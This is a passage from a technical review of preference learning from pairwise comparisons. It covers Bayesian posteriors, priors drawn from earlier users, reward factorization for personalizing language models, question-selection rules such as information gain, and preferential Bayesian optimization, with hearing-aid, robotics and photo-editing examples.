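The Laplace approximation uses a symmetric normal distribution, so it misses the skew in the true posterior. After the person chooses 2 over 4, 4 is unlikely to be much better, but 2 could still be better by any plausible amount. The exact posterior for the difference is therefore skewed toward larger values, with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 1.14. For one answer, the approximation is only slightly off.

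The error can be larger with more answers. Two papers from 2020 compare such approximations with the exact posterior, which is a skew Gaussian process. *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* used seven random comparisons on a test function and found that the Laplace approximation put the average utility far too low and its range far too narrow at some points. *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* used 45 comparisons among 25 points and found that expectation propagation, a slower alternative, was also inaccurate. Both examples use a single artificial function, so they show that the error can be large but not how often.

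*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* recommends sampling from the exact posterior. The probit form makes this possible because each sample combines a draw from a normal distribution with a draw from a truncated normal distribution. Using the exact posterior probably matters more for choosing questions, which depends on the uncertainties, than for recommending a setting, which depends mainly on which estimate is highest.

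#### Costs and failures

The calculations for one person take little computing time. Forty comparisons involve at most 80 different settings, so **K** has at most 80 rows and columns. Computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of settings, which becomes a problem only when the software combines thousands of answers from many people.

Covering the settings is harder. Dividing one parameter's range into four parts gives four regions, but dividing four parameters' ranges this way gives 256, and forty comparisons cover less than a third of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore call what their software learned from forty comparisons a "low-resolution" picture of each person's preferences. Bıyık and colleagues likewise assume that there are only a few features.

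The length scale has a strong influence, and a few dozen answers provide little evidence about it. Doubling it to 2 in the example raises the correlation between neighboring settings from 0.61 to 0.88, so the software generalizes more from each answer. Halving it lowers the correlation to 0.14, so the software learns almost nothing about settings the person hasn't tried. Zhang and colleagues used the same length scale for all four parameters, which assumes preferences change equally fast along each one after the software rescales them all to run from 0 to 1. Separate length scales are more realistic, but each is another number to estimate.

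A small change in a setting can sharply change how much a person likes it. A hearing aid can start to whistle when its amplification passes a certain level, so the best setting may be right next to an unbearable one. A Gaussian process with a long length scale smooths over this sudden drop in preference and may recommend a setting that makes the hearing aid whistle. A shorter length scale allows the model to represent the drop, but it then needs many more answers to locate it.

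*DT-PBO* (2025) replaces the Gaussian process with a decision tree, which can represent sudden changes in preference. The software divides the settings at the point that best separates winners from losers. For every possible dividing point, it counts the comparisons in which the winner was above and the loser below, subtracts the number with the reverse pattern, and picks the point with the largest difference in either direction. It then divides each part in the same way. All settings in a final group share one utility, which the software estimates with the Laplace approximation. On eight artificial test functions, the tree found good options about as efficiently as Gaussian processes, did particularly well on the rugged functions, and ran much faster. The tree is also easier for a clinician to read. But if preferences are smooth, it misses differences within each group, and a few dozen answers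 support only a few groups.

### Where the starting belief comes from

When the person has given few answers, the estimates depend heavily on the prior. A prior that treats all settings alike is cautious, but it wastes questions on settings that hardly anyone likes. If other people have already used the device, their preferences can provide a better prior.

Suppose that among earlier users of the five-setting device, 10% had their ideal at setting 1, 20% at 2, 40% at 3, 20% at 4 and 10% at 5. With these shares as the prior, the answer "2 over 4" gives posterior probabilities of 0.176, 0.352, 0.400, 0.048 and 0.024 for settings 1 to 5. Setting 3 is still the most likely ideal, whereas with equal priors it was less likely than either 1 or 2.

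Data from earlier users can also show which preferences tend to occur together. If people who like strong noise suppression also tend to like less treble, an answer about noise provides information about treble too. In the extreme case, a few numbers describe each person's preferences, and the software only has to find the new person's numbers. A later section covers an ankle exoskeleton that started from the preferences of earlier wearers. Much the same method works for language models, where one person's answers alone would be far too few.

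### Reward factorization

A language model's usual reward model, with its thousands of pooled comparisons, applies one standard to everyone. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, instead treat each person's reward as a mixture of a few base rewards that everyone shares. The reward that person *i* gives to a response is

*r*ᵢ = λᵢ₁*φ*₁ + λᵢ₂*φ*₂ + … + λᵢ*J*​*φ**J*

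where each *φ* is a base reward and each λ is the weight that this person gives it. This is the linear model again, but the software learns the features from data instead of relying on a designer to choose them.

1. Many people compare the same pairs of responses. Their answers form a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair.
2. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks the table into *J* numbers for each person and *J* numbers for each pair, chosen so that multiplying and adding them comes as close as possible to the original answers.
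3. The researchers train a neural network to calculate the *J* base rewards for any response, including new ones. They start from the numbers in step 2, then adjust the network and the people's weights together to make the recorded answers as likely as possible under the Bradley–Terry model. Without the starting numbers, or without a penalty on large weights, the results varied a lot between training runs.
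4. A new person answers some comparisons. The base rewards are now fixed, so the software has to estimate only the *J* weights, which is an ordinary logistic regression. Here too a penalty keeps the weights small, which has the same effect as a normal prior centered on zero.
5. The software chooses each question by looking for the pair whose predicted answer is most uncertain, given what it knows about the weights so far.
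6. To personalize a reply, the language model produces candidates, and the software uses the person's weights to choose among them or guide the writing.

The main experiment used eight base rewards and 84 simulated users. Each user was a language model instructed to prefer two traits, such as formal and concise responses. When another language model labeled what the base rewards measured, its labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", so the method had recovered some of the traits in the users' instructions.

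Personalized responses beat the original model's 77% of the time with five answers from a new simulated user, 83% with ten, and 85% with twenty. Answers to fifteen chosen questions predicted preferences as well as answers to more than forty random ones. A reward model trained on one user's answers alone needed over 500 comparisons to reach full performance. But the simulated users suited the method well, because a few traits determined everything they liked.

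Shenfeld and colleagues also ran a smaller test with 28 real people, all volunteers who were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer made 15 comparisons for the software to learn from, then 15 more between an ordinary GPT-4o response and a personalized one. The personalized responses won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. This result shows that the base rewards, which came from the simulated users, transferred at least partly to real ones.

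The design leaves some doubt about how much of this came from personalization. Every personalized response was a revision of the ordinary one, selected from a large pool of revisions. The volunteers never compared their personalized responses with revisions selected for someone else, so some may simply have liked revised responses better.

### Borrowing from particular people

The software can also keep a separate model of each earlier person and work out which of them the new person resembles. *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* (Li, Liao and Holz, 2025) applied this method to photo editing, with 12 parameters such as contrast and color balance. In each round, people picked the best of 25 versions of a photograph.

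The software stores a Gaussian process for each earlier editing session. In the first round, all these models have equal influence on which versions the new person sees. After that, the software gives more weight to the models that agree more closely with the one it is building of the new person. The earlier models keep their full influence for three rounds, then give way to the new person's own model.

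Thirty-six people took part, in three groups of 12. The first group started with no earlier data and edited photographs to look "warm" or "cold", or as if taken at the golden or blue hour. Their sessions provided the stored models for the other two groups. People in the second group, who had the same four themes, needed an average of 5.86 rounds to reach a result they were satisfied with, compared with 9.54 for the first group. The third group had new themes, such as "vintage" and "winter", and needed an average of 7.41 rounds.

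These averages leave out attempts in which people were still dissatisfied after 15 rounds. Those were 23% of attempts in the first group but only 3% and 4% in the others, so the real benefit was probably larger. But a theme gives people a common goal, and two people making a photograph look warm will probably agree more than two people choosing what they like. Earlier users may therefore be less helpful for fitting a device than they were here. The result for the third group is also less certain, because its themes may have been easier.

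Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, studied a case with more disagreement. They had 20 people judge the same 600 pairs of phone screens that language models had generated. On average, two people agreed on the better screen 62% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had guessed.

Their software describes a new person as a weighted mixture of the earlier ones. It starts with equal weights and updates them with Bayes' rule after each answer, as in the five-setting table, but with earlier people in place of possible ideals. To predict a choice between two new screens, it finds the 100 most similar pairs in the collection and averages the earlier people's answers to them, giving more weight to people who resemble the new person.

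Peng and colleagues tested this by treating each of the 20 people in turn as the new one. With no questions, the software predicted 61.12% of choices correctly, compared with 56.46% for an existing model that rates screens the same way for everyone. Eight chosen questions raised the software's accuracy to 62.05%, a gain of less than one percentage point. Most of the improvement over the existing model came from data on other people's judgments of similar screens.

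The researchers then generated new screens for 12 new people, who each answered eight questions and described their tastes in writing. The screens that the software selected won 60.35% of their comparisons with the alternatives. When a language model used the written descriptions to select from the same candidates, its selections won 50.9%. Peng and colleagues credit the eight answers for most of this advantage, but they did not test a version that used the earlier people's data without the answers. Given the results of the first test, that data may account for much of the advantage.

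### People unlike the earlier ones

For someone with unusual preferences, a prior based on other people can be worse than none. How much worse depends on whether the model gives those preferences a low probability or can't represent them at all.

A person whose ideal setting is unlikely under the prior has to answer more questions. In the example with earlier users, setting 3 starts out four times as likely as setting 5 to be the ideal. Each answer of "4 over 2" makes setting 5 1.76 times more likely relative to setting 3, so a person whose ideal is 5 has to give that answer three times before 5 becomes more likely than 3. With equal priors, once is enough. But if the software gives setting 5 a prior of zero because no earlier user had their ideal there, its probability stays at zero however many questions the person answers, because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior. Giving every setting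 at least a small prior probability avoids this.

Reward factorization has a similar limitation that is harder to notice, since no combination of weights can represent a preference that the base rewards don't cover. In the study by Shenfeld and colleagues, some volunteers preferred the personalized response almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. The researchers suggest that the base rewards, which covered only a few traits, may have missed what the second group cared about. Peng and colleagues' mixture has the same limitation because it can only combine the tastes of 20 people, all with some experience of interface design. It assigns weights that add up to 1 even to someone who resembles none of them.

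The photo-editing method can recover, because the new person's own model eventually outweighs the stored ones, but the first few rounds may be wasted. Li and colleagues warn that stored models of mostly warm photographs could mislead someone who wants a cold one. They suggest that the software detect this and restart without the earlier data, but they did not build or test such a check. One possible warning sign is a run of answers to which the model had assigned a low probability, though a tired or careless person would produce the same pattern.

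## Choosing the question that teaches most about the person

The software can ask forty questions and has hundreds of possible pairs to choose from, so it needs a rule for estimating how useful a pair will be before the person answers. When the goal is to learn the person's whole preference function, a natural score is the information gain, which is how much the software expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about that function.

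### Entropy and information gain

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If the possibilities have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, their entropy is minus the sum of *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ. Five equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 2.32 bits. For a question with two possible answers, one of which has probability *p*, the entropy is

h(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5, 0.53 bits when *p* is 0.88, and zero when the answer is certain.

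In the example of a device with five settings, one of which is the person's ideal, the answer "2 over 4" changed the probabilities from 0.2 each to 0.352, 0.352, 0.200, 0.048 and 0.048. This lowered the entropy from 2.32 bits to 1.94, so the answer removed 0.38 bits of uncertainty. The opposite answer would have given the same probabilities in reverse order, so the question's information gain was 0.38 bits whichever answer the person gave.

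Calculating the gain this way is slow, because the software has to work out a new posterior for each possible answer to each pair. For forty settings, that means 1,560 posteriors before every question. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, use a rearranged formula that gives the same number from the current posterior alone:

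information gain = h(average of *p*) − average of h(*p*)

Here *p* is the chance that the person picks the left-hand option if a particular set of utilities is correct, and both averages are over all the sets of utilities that the posterior allows. The term before the minus sign is the uncertainty about the answer. The term after it is the average uncertainty that would remain even if the software had the person's true utilities, because people don't answer with perfect consistency. The difference is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the person's utilities.

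The table applies the formula to four pairs before the person has answered anything.

| Pair | Uncertainty about the answer | Average uncertainty with the ideal known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| 2 and 4 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 1 and 5 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

In a comparison of settings 2 and 4, the overall chance of choosing 2 is 0.5, so the uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. If the ideal were known, the uncertainty would be 1 bit for an ideal of 3 and 0.53 bits for each of the others, which averages 0.62 bits.

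The scores change after every answer. Once the person has chosen 2 over 4, the gain from comparing 1 and 5 falls from 0.54 to 0.33 bits, because an ideal near 5 is already unlikely. Repeating the question about 2 and 4 would give 0.22 bits. The best pair is now 1 and 4, with 0.35 bits.

A Gaussian process allows infinitely many utility functions, so the software can't list them all to take the averages. Houlsby and colleagues derive a close approximation that needs only two numbers for each pair, the estimated difference in utility, μ, and the standard deviation of that estimate, σ. For the probit form, in units that make the noise in the perceived difference equal to 1, the gain is about

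h(Φ(μ / √(σ² + 1))) − *C* exp(−μ² / (2(σ² + *C*²))) / √(σ² + *C*²)

where *C* = √(π ln 2 / 2), or about 1.04. If the model expects no difference between the options, the gain is 0.28 bits when σ is 1 and 0.67 bits when σ is 3. If it expects a difference of 2 and σ is 1, the gain is only 0.12 bits, because the answer is fairly predictable.

The software picks one question at a time because planning the best series of questions is computationally intractable. Bıyık and colleagues give a theorem showing that questions picked this way provide at least 63% as much information as the best series of the same length, and at least 90% as much as that series if the software asks 2.3 times as many questions. The theorem assumes a finite list of possible questions and exact calculations. However, Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019) write in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* that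 sharp guarantees for this strategy are generally difficult to obtain.

### Unpredictable answers and distant options

All four pairs in the table have almost completely unpredictable answers, yet their gains range from zero to more than half a bit. An unpredictable answer is therefore not necessarily informative. When someone compares setting 3 with itself, the answer is random no matter how much the software learns about them.

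A simpler rule, uncertainty sampling, chooses questions only by how uncertain their answers are. *Active Learning of Linear Embeddings for Gaussian Processes* (2013) explains that this rule keeps the first term of the information-gain formula and drops the other. Houlsby and colleagues point out that this is harmless for numerical measurements with the same noise everywhere, because the dropped term is then the same for every question. When the person chooses between two options, the dropped term depends on the pair, and leaving it out leads the software to keep asking about options the person likes almost equally.

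Near-ties score low on information gain because their second term is large. Bıyık and colleagues therefore describe information gain as a rule for finding easy questions, ones whose answer the software can't predict but the person can give with confidence. They acknowledge that this works only if the response model correctly predicts which questions people find easy.

The usual response model may be wrong about options that are far apart. It assumes the same amount of noise for every pair, so a larger difference in utility always makes the answer more reliable. This favors pairs at opposite ends of the range, such as 1 and 5. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people are also unreliable when two options have little in common. Someone might struggle to choose between a hearing-aid program that is harsh but clear and one that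 is quiet but muffled, even if the programs differ a lot in utility.

Canal and colleagues consider two other assumptions about the scale *k*. If *k* is inversely proportional to the distance between the options, the distance cancels out of the formula, and only the position of the line halfway between them matters. If *k* falls exponentially with distance, answers about very distant options are close to coin tosses. The choice of assumption affects which questions the software asks, so it matters more here than when the software only fits a model to answers it already has.

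### Volume removal, disagreement and regret

Before information gain became popular in robotics, the dominant rule was volume removal, according to Bıyık. In Bayes' rule, the software multiplies each prior probability by the chance of the answer. The products add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the volume that the answer removes. For "2 over 4", the products added up to 0.5, so the answer removed half the volume. Under this rule, the software picks the pair with the largest expected removal.

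The software then divides the products by their total, which can undo the removal. If the person compares setting 3 with itself, every product is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The total is 0.5, so the answer again removes half the volume. But dividing by 0.5 restores every probability to 0.2, so the answer has provided no information about the person. Bıyık and colleagues prove that no pair can score higher than two identical options.

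The next table compares volume removal with two other rules on the same four pairs.

| Pair | Information gain | Expected volume removed | Variance of the predictions | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.15 | 0.496 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.38 | 0.500 | 0.12 | 4 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.54 | 0.500 | 0.15 | 8 |

Volume removal gives a useless pair of identical options the same score as the best pair. It even ranks 3 and 3 above 3 and 4, although comparing 3 and 4 would provide some information. Bıyık explains that the rule has worked in practice only because search algorithms usually stop at another high-scoring pair before they reach one with identical options. An "about equal" button also helps, because two identical options no longer get the top score.

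The variance column measures disagreement among several models. The software keeps a few models that all fit the answers so far and asks about the pair for which their predictions differ most. In the table, each possible ideal serves as one model. Identical options score zero because every model gives each option a 50% chance of being chosen. This rule is convenient for neural networks, because training a few copies is practical while calculating a full posterior is not. However, the copies may all make the same mistake, and their agreement then hides it. Houlsby and colleagues also interpret information gain as disagreement, but across the whole posterior.

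Regret is the utility a person loses by getting someone else's best option instead of their own. If a person with an ideal of 1 received setting 5, they would lose 4. A person with an ideal of 5 who received setting 1 would also lose 4, for a total of 8. A maximum-regret rule selects two plausible sets of utilities with a large total, usually weighted by their probabilities, and the person compares the best option under each. Two sets of utilities with the same best option have zero regret, even though a question that distinguishes them would still provide information gain. This makes maximum regret closer to the rules for finding one good setting, which the next section covers.

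#### Information gain and volume removal with real people

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal in three robot tasks. Fifteen people judged movements of a simulated car and of a simulated robot that tosses objects, and twelve judged movements of a real robot arm. In each task, participants answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced which question. They rated how easy each question was, and gave the information-gain questions significantly higher ratings for ease in all three tasks. For the car and the tossing robot, they also watched the movement that each rule had led to and significantly preferred the one from information gain.

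Easier questions may also speed up learning. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), by the same group, reports that in simulations, information gain led to fewer wrong answers, especially to the early questions, and faster learning. These results show that information gain is better than a rule with a known defect, but not how it compares with disagreement or maximum regret.

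### Info-Synth

Info-Synth (Nadagouda and colleagues, May 2026) constructs a new pair of options for each question instead of choosing a pair from a list. As in Jamieson and Nowak's method, every option is a point in a space, and the person prefers options closer to their ideal point. Info-Synth's response model penalizes pairs whose options are too far apart.

The model assumes that a person perceives the squared distance of each option from their ideal with some error, and that the typical error grows in proportion to the squared distance. If *D*A and *D*B are the squared distances of the two options, then

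P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*D*B − *D*A) / (σ₀√(*D*A² + *D*B²))))

where σ₀ sets the overall amount of noise. Suppose σ₀ is 0.5. If one option is one step from the ideal and the other is two steps away, the person picks the closer one 81% of the time. If they are nine and ten steps away, the figure is only 57%. Under constant noise, the person would be more reliable with the distant pair, because the difference in squared distance is 19 instead of 3.

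With this model, Info-Synth constructs each question as follows.

1. It draws samples from the posterior. Their average is the current best estimate of the ideal point, and their spread shows how uncertain the estimate is in each direction.
2. It puts the midpoint of the pair at the best estimate. If the posterior is symmetric, both answers are then equally likely, so the uncertainty about the answer is a full bit.
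3. It lines up the two options along the direction of greatest uncertainty. If the software is unsure how much treble a wearer likes but has nearly settled the noise suppression, the two settings will differ mainly in treble.
4. It searches for the separation at which the person's answer should be most reliable. When the options are very close together, the ideal is usually about equally far from both. When they are very far apart, both distances are large and nearly equal, so the noise hides the difference. As a rough guide, each option should be √*V* from the best estimate, where *V* is the sum of the variances in all directions.
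5. The person answers, and the software updates the posterior.

In the five-setting example, the ideal has a mean of 3 and a variance of 2 before any answers. The rough guide puts the options at about 1.6 and 4.4, a little closer together than 1 and 5, the best pair under constant noise. After the earlier answer "2 over 4", the posterior mean is 2.1 and the variance is 1.2, so the next options would be at about 1.0 and 3.2.

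The pairs get closer together as the posterior narrows, which exposes a weakness in the response model. If one option is exactly at the ideal, *D*A is zero and *D*B cancels out. With σ₀ at 0.5, the model then predicts that the person will pick the ideal 88% of the time, even when the other option is too similar for anyone to notice the difference. Late in a session, Info-Synth could therefore present people with settings they can't tell apart. Adding a just noticeable difference to the model would address this, but Nadagouda and colleagues do not include one.

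Some applications have only a fixed set of options, such as texts that someone has already written. Replacing each constructed point with the nearest real option can make the question less useful, because the new pair may have a different midpoint or direction. Nadagouda and colleagues instead search for a pair of real options whose midpoint and direction are both close to the intended ones. They use a quick test to shortlist pairs, then calculate the information gain only for the shortlisted pairs.

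#### The tests

The first tests used artificial data, with simulated people who each answered 100 questions. Info-Synth located their ideal points more accurately than randomly constructed pairs did. It did about as well as an older method for constructing pairs when there was almost no noise, and clearly better when there was more. But the older method was built for a different response model, as Nadagouda and colleagues acknowledge, and each experiment had only five trials.

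Another test used choices that three people had already made between summaries of Reddit posts. Each person had judged between 837 and 1,874 pairs, and the software could ask only about those. The shortlist method predicted preferences about as well as calculating the information gain of every available pair, and it chose questions much faster. With a shortlist of 20% of the pairs, it was faster still but needed somewhat more questions.

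The third test tuned three parameters that control how a simulated wheeled robot follows a path. A program stood in for the person and chose between two runs by how far the robot strayed from the path. It became more reliable as the difference between the runs grew, so this test can't support the idea that people struggle to compare very different options. Info-Synth did best in every experiment, although scoring a pool of candidate pairs sometimes came close.

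The only human answers were for the summaries, and they came from stored pairs that Info-Synth had not constructed. These tests do not show that people find Info-Synth's questions easier to answer, or that noise grows with distance from the ideal as the model assumes.

### Reducing the wait

Information gain takes little time to calculate when there are few pairs. Forty settings form 780 pairs, so 1,000 samples from the posterior require 780,000 probabilities, which a computer can calculate almost instantly. Four parameters with ten levels each produce nearly 50 million pairs, which would require about 50 billion probabilities.

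One solution is to score only a random subset of the pairs. Canal and colleagues also propose a score that takes less computation. It rises with the spread of the posterior in the direction from one option to the other, and falls with the distance between the best estimate and the line halfway between the options. The software uses the samples only once per question, to calculate the mean and spread, and then scores each pair with simple arithmetic. For the 50 million pairs, this takes roughly 250 times fewer operations.

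They tested this score in simulated searches through 10,000 foods, which they had arranged in a space according to 958,479 human judgments of similarity. Over 80 questions, the score located the simulated people's tastes about as accurately as full information gain, which takes more computation. When the noise in the simulated answers followed a different formula from the one built into the software, accuracy fell, but the score still did about as well as full information gain.

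Constructing a pair avoids the need for a list of possible pairs. Info-Synth does this in about the same time however many pairs are possible, because its formulas give the midpoint and direction directly and only the separation requires a search. Constructing robot movements is much harder because each one is a whole sequence of actions. When Biyik and colleagues tried it for a robot arm, they could not produce questions in a reasonable time.

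Preparing ten questions at once requires a way to keep them varied. According to *BatchBALD* (2019), the usual practice is to score each question separately and take the ten best, but these may all be versions of the same question. Finding the ten questions that work best together is impractical, because even a list of 200 questions has more than 20 million billion possible batches of ten.

Biyik and colleagues' main method uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that favors varied sets. For a batch of two questions, the score is

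*q*₁²*q*₂²(1 − *S*²)

where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the information gains of the questions and *S* is their similarity, from 0 to 1. Two questions that each gain 0.5 bits score 0.012 if their similarity is 0.9. Replacing one of them with a question that gains only 0.3 bits but has a similarity of 0.1 raises the score to 0.022. The method builds a batch by repeatedly adding the question that raises the score most. A simpler method, successive elimination, starts with many good questions, finds the two most similar, removes the less informative one, and repeats until ten are left.

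The researchers compared these methods with four others, using 100 simulated users in each of five robot tasks. The determinantal method learned fastest in four tasks and successive elimination in the fifth. Taking the ten highest scores was the worst method overall. The simulated users never made mistakes, so the test doesn't show how well the methods work with inconsistent answers.

Batches save time, but the software chooses each question with less information. With forty questions in batches of ten, it updates its estimates only three times before the last batch. It chooses the first ten questions before it has any answers, although early answers tend to be the most useful. Biyik and colleagues suggest starting with small batches and making them larger later. When the person needs several seconds to try each option, the software can use that time to prepare a follow-up question for each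 of the two possible answers, then ask the one that applies.

### A limit for every selection rule

However well the software chooses its questions, it can't learn more than one bit from each answer. Canal and colleagues use this fact to prove a lower bound on the error. Suppose that the person's ideal is a point in a cube with *d* dimensions and sides of length 1, and that every point is equally likely beforehand. After *i* comparisons, the mean squared distance between the estimate and the true ideal is at least

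*d* × 2^(−2*i*/*d*) / (2π*e*)

for every selection rule and every way of calculating the estimate. To halve this minimum, the person has to answer *d*/2 more questions. That is 2 questions with four parameters and 20 with forty.

The table shows the minimum error after forty questions, as a share of the initial error. The right-hand column shows the result of the same argument when each answer provides only half a bit.

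| Parameters | Minimum error left, one bit per answer | Minimum error left, half a bit per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | less than 0.001% | 0.07% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 4% |
| 20 | 4% | 18% |
| 40 | 18% | 35% |

For a device with four parameters, the bound hardly matters, because noise and a poorly fitting model will cause much larger errors. With twenty or more parameters, forty answers can't locate the ideal precisely, however well the questions are chosen. The software needs a better starting estimate, such as one based on earlier users, or a way to describe people's preferences with fewer numbers.

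Canal and colleagues also show that reducing entropy does not guarantee a small error. Low entropy means the ideal lies in a region of small volume, but that region can be long and thin. The software might have determined three of a hearing aid's parameters almost exactly while the fourth remains very uncertain. This is one reason both their quick-to-compute score and Info-Synth favor pairs that differ in the direction of greatest uncertainty.

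## Choosing the question that finds the best setting

If a hearing-aid wearer only wants one good program, asking which of two terrible-sounding settings is worse uses up a question without changing which program they take home. Preferential Bayesian optimization searches for a person's best option using comparisons and a probabilistic preference model. Most of its rules for choosing questions favor pairs in which at least one option could still be the best.

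A poor setting can still be worth including in a question, because people usually answer more reliably when one option is clearly better. The device with five settings shows the trade-off.

### One person, two different questions

After the person chose setting 2 over setting 4, the five settings' probabilities of being the ideal were 0.352, 0.352, 0.200, 0.048 and 0.048. Setting 2 was the best recommendation, with an expected utility of −0.79. The next question under information gain was setting 1 against setting 4.

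Another rule is to choose the pair with the highest expected utility of the best option, or EUBO. For each possible ideal, the software takes the utility of the better option in the pair, then averages these utilities, weighted by the current probabilities. For settings 1 and 2, the better option has a utility of 0 if the ideal is 1 or 2, −1 if it is 3, −2 if it is 4 and −3 if it is 5, so the average is −0.44. Every other pair has a lower average, so the software next asks the person to compare 1 and 2.

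The last two columns of the table show how good the recommendation would be after one more answer. For each possible answer, the software updates the probabilities and recommends the setting with the highest expected utility. The figures are averages over the two answers.

| Pair | Information gain | Expected utility of the better option | Expected utility of the recommendation | The same, if the person makes no mistake |
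|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.15 | −0.44 | −0.71 | −0.44 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.35 | −0.60 | −0.65 | −0.50 |
| 2 and 4 again | 0.22 | −0.60 | −0.69 | −0.60 |

If the person makes no mistakes, 1 against 2 is the better question, because these are the two most likely ideals and the answer determines which one to recommend. But their utilities always differ by exactly 1, so at a scale of 1 the person picks the worse one 27% of the time. EUBO doesn't include this risk, since it uses the utility of the better option as if the person were certain to choose it. Setting 4 is unlikely to be the ideal, but it makes a clearer comparison with 1. Someone whose ideal is 1 will choose 1 over 4 about 95% of the time.

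Information gain therefore leads to the better recommendation here, but it won't always, because it counts information equally whether or not it affects the recommendation.

*Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022) introduced EUBO for pairs and proved that it picks the best question when only one is left to ask and answers contain no errors. In *qEUBO*, Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023) extended the proof to longer lists and calculated how much errors can worsen the recommendation. For pairs under the Bradley–Terry model, the recommendation after EUBO's question is at most 0.28/*k* worse than the best question would achieve with error-free answers, where *k* is the scale. In the example, this guarantees at least −0.72, and the actual figure is −0.71.

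### The main rules

#### Expected utility of the best option

With a Gaussian process, the software can calculate EUBO directly.

1. For each candidate pair, it takes the estimated utilities μA and μB, and the standard deviation *s* of the difference between them.
2. It scores the pair as μAΦ(*δ*/*s*) + μBΦ(−*δ*/*s*) + *s*φ(*δ*/*s*), where *δ* is μA − μB and φ is the standard normal density.
3. The person compares the highest-scoring pair, and the software updates its estimates.
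4. When the budget runs out, the software recommends the setting with the highest estimated utility.

The score rises with both the estimates and the uncertainty. Suppose the current best setting has an estimated utility of 0.5. Pairing it with a similar setting estimated at 0.4 scores 0.65 if *s* is 0.5. Pairing it with a little-known setting estimated at 0 scores 1.07 if *s* is 2, so the software asks about the second pair.

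Later in a session, the two options can become nearly identical. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (Wu and Gardner, 2026) reports this on a test function with two parameters, where EUBO's pairs "collapsed" around the estimated best setting. EUBO still did slightly better than its rival. The simulated user never made mistakes, so even tiny differences provided information, but a person who couldn't tell the two options apart would be guessing.

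The rival was the knowledge gradient, which maximizes the fourth column of the table directly. For every pair, the software works out what its best recommendation would be after each possible answer. With a Gaussian process, earlier methods had to approximate this step, but Wu and Gardner found a simple formula for it. In units that make the noise in the perceived difference equal to 1, the answer "A over B" raises the estimated utility of any setting by

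φ(τ)/Φ(τ) × *c*/√(*s*² + 1)

where τ = *δ*/√(*s*² + 1) and *c* is the covariance between that setting's utility and the difference between A and B. Settings that resemble A more than B go up, and settings that resemble B more go down.

Wu and Gardner tested the knowledge gradient on six functions with two to seven parameters. When comparing settings from the best 1%, the simulated user gave wrong answers 10% of the time, or 30% in a harder version. The knowledge gradient beat EUBO, expected improvement and random questions on five of the six functions at the lower error rate, and it stayed competitive at the higher one. It can be too cautious, though. In the two-parameter case, the software assumed noise when there was none, so it kept the options further apart than necessary.

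#### Two random draws

Thompson sampling uses chance to balance promising settings against unfamiliar ones.

1. The software draws one complete utility function at random from the posterior and finds its best setting.
2. It draws a second function and finds that one's best setting.
3. The person compares the two settings, and the software updates the posterior.

In the five-setting example, each draw is one possible ideal. The two draws match 29% of the time, and the software then has to draw again. Otherwise, it compares settings 1 and 2 in 35% of cases and settings 1 and 4 in 5%. It would almost never compare 4 with 5, because both draws would have to be unlikely ideals.

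As the software becomes more certain, the two draws match more often. Once one setting has a 90% chance of being the best, at least 81% of the pairs would consist of that setting twice. But early in a search with many parameters, the posterior allows high utilities almost anywhere the person hasn't tried, so both draws may land on remote settings that the person turns out to dislike.

*Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2017) uses a draw differently. For each setting, the software calculates the average probability that it would beat the others if the drawn function were correct, then chooses the setting with the highest average as the first option. The method needs this average over the whole range of settings, which Astudillo and colleagues consider impractical even with a moderate number of parameters. CoSpar, an exoskeleton method covered in a later section, also uses random draws.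 In *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Astudillo, Li and colleagues say they give the first proof that Thompson sampling converges in this kind of search.

#### The current best against an uncertain challenger

A third rule treats each question as a title match.

1. The setting with the highest estimated utility is the champion.
2. The challenger is the setting whose result against the champion the model is most uncertain about.
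3. The person compares them, and the software updates its estimates and picks a new champion if necessary.

Every question includes the champion, so the software keeps testing whether another setting is better. This can also slow the search, because comparing two other settings might be more informative. In the five-setting example, the champion is 2 but the best question is 1 against 4. The challenger may also be a poor candidate. If the software measures uncertainty by how much its prediction varies across the possible ideals, the challenger is setting 4, which has only a 5% chance of being the ideal, and the person would have to repeat the first question.

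*Efficient Exploration in Binary and Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2021) compared eight rules and random choice over 80 simulated questions, repeating each experiment 40 times. The uncertain challenger tied for first place with a rule that adds a bonus for uncertainty to the estimated utility. A rule that Nielsen and colleagues designed for hearing aids, which pairs the person's last choice with a new setting, came third, and two versions of Thompson sampling came fourth and fifth. Astudillo and colleagues show that the hearing-aid rule is EUBO with one of the two options fixed. The comparison didn't include the full version of EUBO.

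#### Where expected improvement fails

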